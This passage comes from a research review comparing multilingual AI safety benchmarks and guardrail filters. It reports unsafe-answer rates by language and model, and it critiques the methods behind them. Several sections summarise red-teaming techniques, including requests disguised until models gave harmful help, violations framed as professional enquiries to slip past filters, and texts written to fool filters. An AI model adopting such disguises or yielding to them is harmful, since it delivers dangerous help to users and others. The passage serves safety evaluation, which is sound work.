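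How far this falls short of the target depends on whether a rating of 3 counts as a pass. That rating means the translation is clumsy but the harmful intent is still recognisable. The pass rate is 95.8%, close to the target, if those translations count and 88.8% if they don't. The raters also had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. The result doesn't cover the other six languages, for which the researchers had no native speakers to rate the translations.

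A second fault is that some of the English originals look harmless. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge how harmful each prompt looked from its wording, and it rated 45 of the 315 (14.3%) as harmless or mostly harmless. One asks how to protect a credit card from criminals. A likely reason is that Deng and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each conversation in the Anthropic collection, and people who want to provoke a harmful answer often begin with an innocent question.

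Such prompts can distort an unsafe rate considerably, adding 14 points in the extreme case where a model answers all 45 helpfully and the judge counts every answer as unsafe. They matter less for comparisons between languages, because a prompt that is innocent in English is usually innocent in Thai as well. The effect would therefore appear in *β*, not in *τ*. In line with this, the researchers found no significant link between how harmless a prompt looked and its *τ*.

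### Cultural references

Some prompts may have large gaps because they refer to things that mean little in the other language. To check this, native speakers examined 30 prompts with extreme gaps and perfect translation ratings, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Several refer to American institutions, such as the FBI or social security numbers, or to Americans whom few people in Thailand would recognise. In five of the 12, the request came across differently than in English, for example as less threatening.

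It is hard to say how much of the gaps cultural mismatch explains. The other 18 items mostly involved ideas that people understand everywhere, and there was no comparison with items whose gaps were small. MultiJail comes largely from English-speaking testers and may be full of American references, so perhaps 12 of any 30 prompts would show a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that culture accounts for some of the large gaps but is unlikely to be a major cause overall.

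### Checks on the judge

Two people each labelled 300 answers, 30 per language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93.2% and 96.6% of them. Average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and between 0.73 and 0.74 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. With only 30 answers per language, one or two disagreements can produce a difference of this size. Native speakers judged the answers in Bengali, Chinese and Thai. The check in the other non-English languages relied on Google Translate, which could hide the same problems from both the people and GPT-5.2.

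Changing the judge affected the unsafe rates more than the order of the models. The least safe Grok configuration had an unsafe rate of about 28% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 27% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% with Claude as the judge.

Judges also disagreed more about items with large gaps, giving conflicting labels to 17.7% of the answers for the 100 items with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% for the rest. Over all items, the correlation between gap size and disagreement was only about 0.10, so unreliable labels can't explain most gaps. A developer who uses the list of large gaps to find weak spots should still have people read the answers first.

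### Predicting answers that the model has not seen

If *τ* describes something real, it should help predict answers that were not used to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding a random fifth of the answers, then all answers from one model family, and then all answers in one language. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

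| Method | Random fifth hidden | One family hidden | One language hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe rate of each language | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.500 |
| Safe rate of each model | 0.701 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| Safe rate of each prompt in each language | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.500 |
| Formula without *τ* | 0.887 | 0.807 | 0.875 |
| Full formula | 0.939 | 0.834 | 0.875 |

The first row matters most for the idea of a resource gradient. Predicting whether an answer will be safe from the prompt's language alone is barely better than guessing, partly because the families have opposite patterns that cancel out in the average. Knowing both the specific prompt and its language is far more informative.

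When a random fifth of the answers is hidden, adding *τ* improves the predictions for them from 0.887 to 0.939. This test is fairly easy, because the remaining data usually include other answers by the same model to the same prompt. When a whole language is hidden, *τ* can't help, because there are no answers in that language from which to estimate it. The formula still does well because it uses estimates of each model's safety and each prompt's difficulty from the other languages.

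When all the results from one model family are hidden, a simple table of how often other families' models answered each prompt safely in each language predicts them better than the full formula does. The formula needs answers from a family to estimate how safe its models are and in which languages they are less safe. Existing results can suggest which prompts are likely to cause trouble for a new company's model, but someone still has to test the model in each language.

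## Prompts written for a particular country or culture

A prompt about the FBI tests a model on American life even when it is perfectly translated. A model could refuse it in Korean but explain how to cheat tenants out of their *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that many Korean renters pay their landlord. Translated English prompts also tend to leave out slurs that exist in only one language, speech that is illegal in only some countries, and conflicts over caste or religion that an American author might not think of.

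Some researchers have therefore built prompts around particular countries, as LinguaSafe and RTP-LX do for part of their material. The cost is that the languages no longer share the same questions:

difference between two unsafe rates = effect of the language + effect of the different prompts

A parallel benchmark uses the same prompts translated into each language, so differences between the prompts contribute little to the gap in unsafe output rates, apart from translation errors. Their contribution could be large when prompts are written locally, and it can't be measured from the rates alone.

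### Global and local harms

The Aya red-teaming set, described in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), is an early attempt to separate global harms from local ones. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful output to find a model's weaknesses. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 prompts, about 900 per language. They labelled a harm "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, as with questions about suicide methods, and "local" if recognising it requires knowing the culture or its history. One local prompt, in Filipino, disparages the Badjao, an indigenous group that the education system has left out.

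Local prompts make up 34% of the total, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. These shares depend on what the writers chose to write about, so they don't show that local harms are more common in the Philippines.

The researchers tested an early version of Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, in six of the languages, with GPT-4 judging the answers. They then trained it to prefer safer answers, using only global examples, only local ones, or both. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. The first row is calculated from the reductions they report.

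| Version of the model | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Trained on global examples | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Trained on local examples | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Trained on both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that global harms are slightly easier to reduce than local ones, because training on both kinds cut global harms by 64% and local harms by 60%. But the model gave harmful answers to global prompts more often than to local ones, both before and after training.

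GPT-4, the judge, may have missed some harmful answers. In a sample of the original model's answers, people rated 56.7% as harmful and GPT-4 only 30.8%. If GPT-4 overlooks local insults more often than open requests for dangerous help, the true order could be reversed.

Training on local examples alone worked best for both kinds of harm, which suggests that much of what the model learned was not specific to one culture. French was an exception to the general improvement, as its local harms increased after training on both kinds, even though its overall rate of harm fell.

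Because the writers' prompts could differ in severity, Aakanksha and colleagues made a second test by translating the English prompts into the other five languages. They used the original prompts to compare local and global harms, and the translated ones to compare training methods on equal terms. Neither test includes a language that is low-resource on the Common Crawl scale.

### Ten countries with local frauds and conflicts

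*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses local content much more extensively. The benchmark has 5,500 test cases covering ten country-language pairs. Of these, 4,500 are harmful requests and 1,000 test whether a model notices a cultural mistake. The researchers ran it on 37 models.

The harmful requests cover 50 types of harm per country. Half are the same for every country, such as phone scams, and half are specific to the country, such as *jeonse* fraud. Language models with web search proposed the local types and wrote the requests, and two native speakers per country chose among them. Other models then disguised each request until GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash had, in turn, given harmful help. This produced 450 prompts per country.

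The table shows the unsafe rate in percent for four of the ten large international models and the average for all ten. Partial or indirect guidance counts as unsafe.

| Country and language | Average of ten models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 34.5 | 4.0 | 40.4 | 3.1 | 94.0 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 38.7 | 2.9 | 42.0 | 29.1 | 90.2 |
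| Türkiye, Turkish | 39.1 | 3.8 | 33.8 | 31.3 | 96.2 |
| India, Hindi | 42.2 | 1.8 | 48.7 | 35.8 | 93.1 |
| France, French | 43.6 | 3.3 | 52.9 | 34.4 | 96.2 |
| Germany, German | 43.9 | 4.9 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 94.7 |
| Japan, Japanese | 47.9 | 6.0 | 58.0 | 21.1 | 92.9 |
| Spain, Spanish | 48.3 | 4.2 | 50.2 | 48.2 | 96.4 |
| South Korea, Korean | 52.8 | 7.1 | 45.3 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| UAE, Arabic | 57.0 | 21.1 | 63.8 | 26.2 | 68.7 |

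The US prompts had the lowest average, but the averages for the other countries don't follow the resource levels of their languages. The models did better on the Indonesian and Turkish prompts than on the Spanish and Japanese ones. The Emirati prompts were the worst for Claude Opus 4.6 and the best for Llama 4 Maverick.

Language ability does not explain the order either. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the models' average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English. After removing the average differences between models and between languages, Choi and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and the unsafe rate (−0.03).

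The selection of prompts makes some comparisons unfair. OpenAI's and Google's models faced attacks that had already worked on models from the same companies, but Anthropic's models did not face such attacks. Selection may also make differences between countries harder to see. If the three trial models were easy to fool in Turkish, mildly disguised requests would have been enough to fool them, and other models would find the Turkish prompts easier to refuse.

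The average unsafe rate was only slightly higher for country-specific harm types (45.3%) than for shared ones (44.2%). Even if we treat the prompts as independent, only Grok's gap, 4.3 points, is too large to be easily explained by sampling error. The shared types also contain local details, such as the names of local banks, so the comparison probably understates the effect of local content. Still, these results don't suggest that safeguards fail because a fraud is unfamiliar.

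### Models that look safe because they misunderstand

The other 27 models, three from each of the nine countries outside the United States, specialise in the local language. Choi and colleagues tested each model on its own country's prompts. Some models had low rates of unsafe answers, so the researchers split the safe answers into proper refusals and "neutral safe" ones, which correspond to the invalid responses in earlier tests.

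Across the 27 models, the unsafe rate and the neutral-safe rate had a correlation of −0.81, so models that gave harmful help less often tended to give useless answers more often. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation partly follows from how the rates are calculated. The unsafe, neutral-safe and refusal rates add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. If all three varied equally between models, any two would have a correlation of −0.5 for this reason alone.

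The individual results are more convincing. The table gives percentages for the seven local models with unsafe rates below 35%. The last column leaves out the neutral-safe answers.

| Model | Country | Unsafe | Neutral safe | Proper refusal | Unsafe among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 | 22 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 | 39 |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 32 |
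| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 | 89 |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 48 |
| Iberian-7B | Spain | 32.9 | 27.1 | 40.0 | 45 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 | 35 |

The two Indian models can be compared directly because they answered the same Hindi prompts. Param2-17B properly refused only 3.1% of the requests, and its usable answers were nearly always harmful. Sarvam-105B interpreted almost all the requests correctly and refused nearly two thirds. Param2-17B nevertheless looks safer by the usual unsafe rate.

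CroissantLLM's figures exclude 100 of its 450 prompts, mostly because they were too long for the model to process. Counting every excluded response as unsafe barely changes the overall correlation, which becomes −0.79. The ten international models produced almost no neutral-safe answers, so misunderstanding can't explain why their results differ between countries.

GPT-5.2 assigned the labels, which matched those of native speakers on 82.9% of a sample from seven countries. Native speakers did not check the labels for France, Indonesia or Türkiye.

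In the remaining 1,000 cases, the user asks for help with an ordinary task rather than something harmful, but one detail breaks a local norm, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye. The ten international models identified the problem in 49.9% of these cases on average, compared with 83.2% when asked directly about the sensitive act, so they often failed to apply a norm they could identify when asked.

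Detecting cultural problems is a separate skill from refusing harmful requests. The two were not significantly correlated among the seven international models whose weights are not public. Grok 4.20, for example, had a lower unsafe rate than GPT-5.4 but detected only 25.4% of the cultural problems, compared with GPT-5.4's 64.4%.

### Prompts based on regional AI rules

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. These cover 13 language settings, with French in France and Canada counted separately. GPT-5 extracted the rules from each document in its original language. Language models then wrote texts in that language that break or respect the rules, with no translation at any stage. The dataset has about 51,000 items, of which 20,000 are for testing.

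BabelSafe tests guardrails, which are separate filters that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows recall, the percentage of unsafe texts that a filter catches. The disguised requests present the violation as a professional or administrative enquiry.

| Filter | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44 | 4 | 3 |
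| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67 | 21 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94 | 72 | 44 |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99 | 97 | 49 |

The last two filters had a large advantage because they received the relevant rule with each text. Zhao and colleagues also trained BabelGuard on their own data.

Many of the rules forbid things like hiding a required AI label or running a system without human oversight, which filters for violence and hate speech aren't designed to catch. The low scores show that general filters don't enforce regional AI rules, which is a different problem from weaker protection in certain languages.

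BabelSafe's content is also only partly local, since its Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish sets all draw on the EU AI Act. None of its 13 settings involves a low-resource language, and the number of rules differs between settings, so it can't test whether safety varies with a language's resources.

### Local prompts in translation

Several teams have tried to make prompts both locally relevant and comparable across languages by collecting local prompts and then translating them. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for Singapore with a benchmark called RabakBench. The benchmark starts with 1,341 texts in Singlish, including forum comments, comments rewritten as requests, and 293 texts written to fool existing filters. GPT-4o mini translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using human-approved translations as examples. This gives 5,364 items, with the same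 content in all four languages.

The researchers tested 13 filters and reported the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows seven of the filters, in percent.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
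| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

Some filters are almost useless in Tamil, including Perspective API, which doesn't support the language. Others show little or no decline, and Llama Guard 4 has its best score in Tamil. As with chat models, the size and direction of the gap depend on the product.

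A filter can get a high F1 score without distinguishing safe texts from unsafe ones, because 76.6% of the items are unsafe. A filter that flagged every text would have 100% recall and 76.6% precision, for an F1 score of 86.7%, which is higher than the average of any of the 13 filters. Llama Guard 4's result in Tamil could therefore come partly from flagging more texts, both safe and unsafe.

False alarms matter in Singapore because Singlish speakers use violent exaggeration to express ordinary frustration. Chua and colleagues found that most filters labelled one such phrase as a serious risk of self-harm. A benchmark translated from English would probably not contain that phrase.

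*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) applies a similar method to South Asia. It uses 500 English prompts about matters such as caste, religion and local health myths, a quarter of them harmless, which native speakers translated into 12 Indic languages for a total of 6,000. Ten models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. That figure can be low even if most versions get the same label. If each version had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, independently of the others, all 12 would match about 12% of the time. The result therefore does not mean that changing the language changes the label in nearly 90% of cases, as the researchers suggest. A safe answer in Hindi and a refusal in Odia also count as disagreement, although neither is harmful. Because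 the same local prompts were translated into every language, the Indic languages can be compared with one another, but the 12.8% figure measures consistency and doesn't show which languages are less safe.

### An African benchmark

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) draws its local knowledge from 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. The experts wrote 8,091 queries for Google's Amplify Initiative, and *UbuntuGuard* uses some of the English ones as starting points. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should handle each query. Two other models wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them. Google Translate then translated the rules and conversations, which make up the test items, into African languages.

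An automatic quality check removed many of the translations. The Igbo set shrank from 388 items to 98 and the Nyanja set from 144 to 39, and the researchers dropped Tumbuka. That left 2,307 items in ten languages. Native speakers helped set the pass mark in only four languages, with one person reading 20 items in each.

The researchers then measured how well eight guardrails and seven general models used as guardrails detect broken rules. The table shows F1 scores in percent for six of these 15 models.

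| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Most models did worse when the conversation was in an African language, and worse still when the rules were also in one. If about half of the conversations break the rules, as the design implies, flagging every conversation would give an F1 score of 67%. CultureGuard scores no higher than that in the last column, despite its strong result in English.

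Errors also varied a lot between the African languages. With everything translated, the average error rate was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The higher rates in Luganda and Nyanja may partly reflect poor translations of the rules, and the Nyanja figure is based on only 39 items. Translation quality seems less likely to explain the errors in Ewe. The Ewe rules and conversations scored above 95% on the automatic check, yet the error rate with English rules was 41%, compared with 19% in Swahili. However, the automatic check may be unreliable in Ewe, and no Ewe speaker reviewed the translations.

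### What each design can show

A benchmark can show a resource gradient only if it covers languages at different resource levels and its prompts are equally difficult in every language. Few of the local benchmarks meet both conditions.

| Benchmark | Same content across languages? | What it scores | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya red-teaming set, original prompts | no | model answers | whether a model handles local harms worse than global ones |
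| Aya red-teaming set, translated prompts | yes | model answers | differences between six well-supported languages |
| XL-SafetyBench | no | model answers | which models fail on each country's harms |
| BabelSafe | no | filters | whether filters enforce regional AI rules |
| RabakBench | yes | filters | differences between Singapore's languages |
| IndicSafe | yes | model answers | differences between 12 Indic languages |
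| UbuntuGuard | between English and each African language | filters | losses from English to an African language |

RabakBench, IndicSafe and UbuntuGuard come closest to testing for a gradient, but two of them test filters. A filter's failure to catch harmful Tamil text isn't proof that a chat model will produce it.

A better design would write prompts in several countries and translate each set into the others' languages. Comparing versions of the same prompt would show the effect of the language, and comparing different countries' prompts in one language would show the effect of the content. Choi and colleagues did part of this with the cultural cases from seven countries, giving the models each case in English and in the local language. On average, the models noticed 47.5% of the problems in either language, compared with 69.5% for the US cases, so most of that gap comes from the content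 of the cases and very little from the language. English results were slightly better for the four non-European countries and slightly worse for the three European ones. The researchers didn't repeat this with the harmful requests, where the cause of the gap between countries remains unknown.

The local benchmarks agree with translated tests on several points. Unsafe rates vary far more between models than between languages. In XL-SafetyBench, the average unsafe rate ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, while the country averages ranged from 34.5% to 57.0%. English is often the safest language, but the others follow no regular order. Weak models can also seem safe because they don't understand the request, as Deng and colleagues found with Vicuna.

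The results for Grok conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that every Grok configuration was least safe in English on MultiJail, but on XL-SafetyBench, Grok 4.20 had an unsafe rate of 3.1% on the US prompts and at least 21.1% on those for every other country. The difference could come from the model version, the disguised requests or the local content, and only a test with the same prompts in every language could separate these causes.
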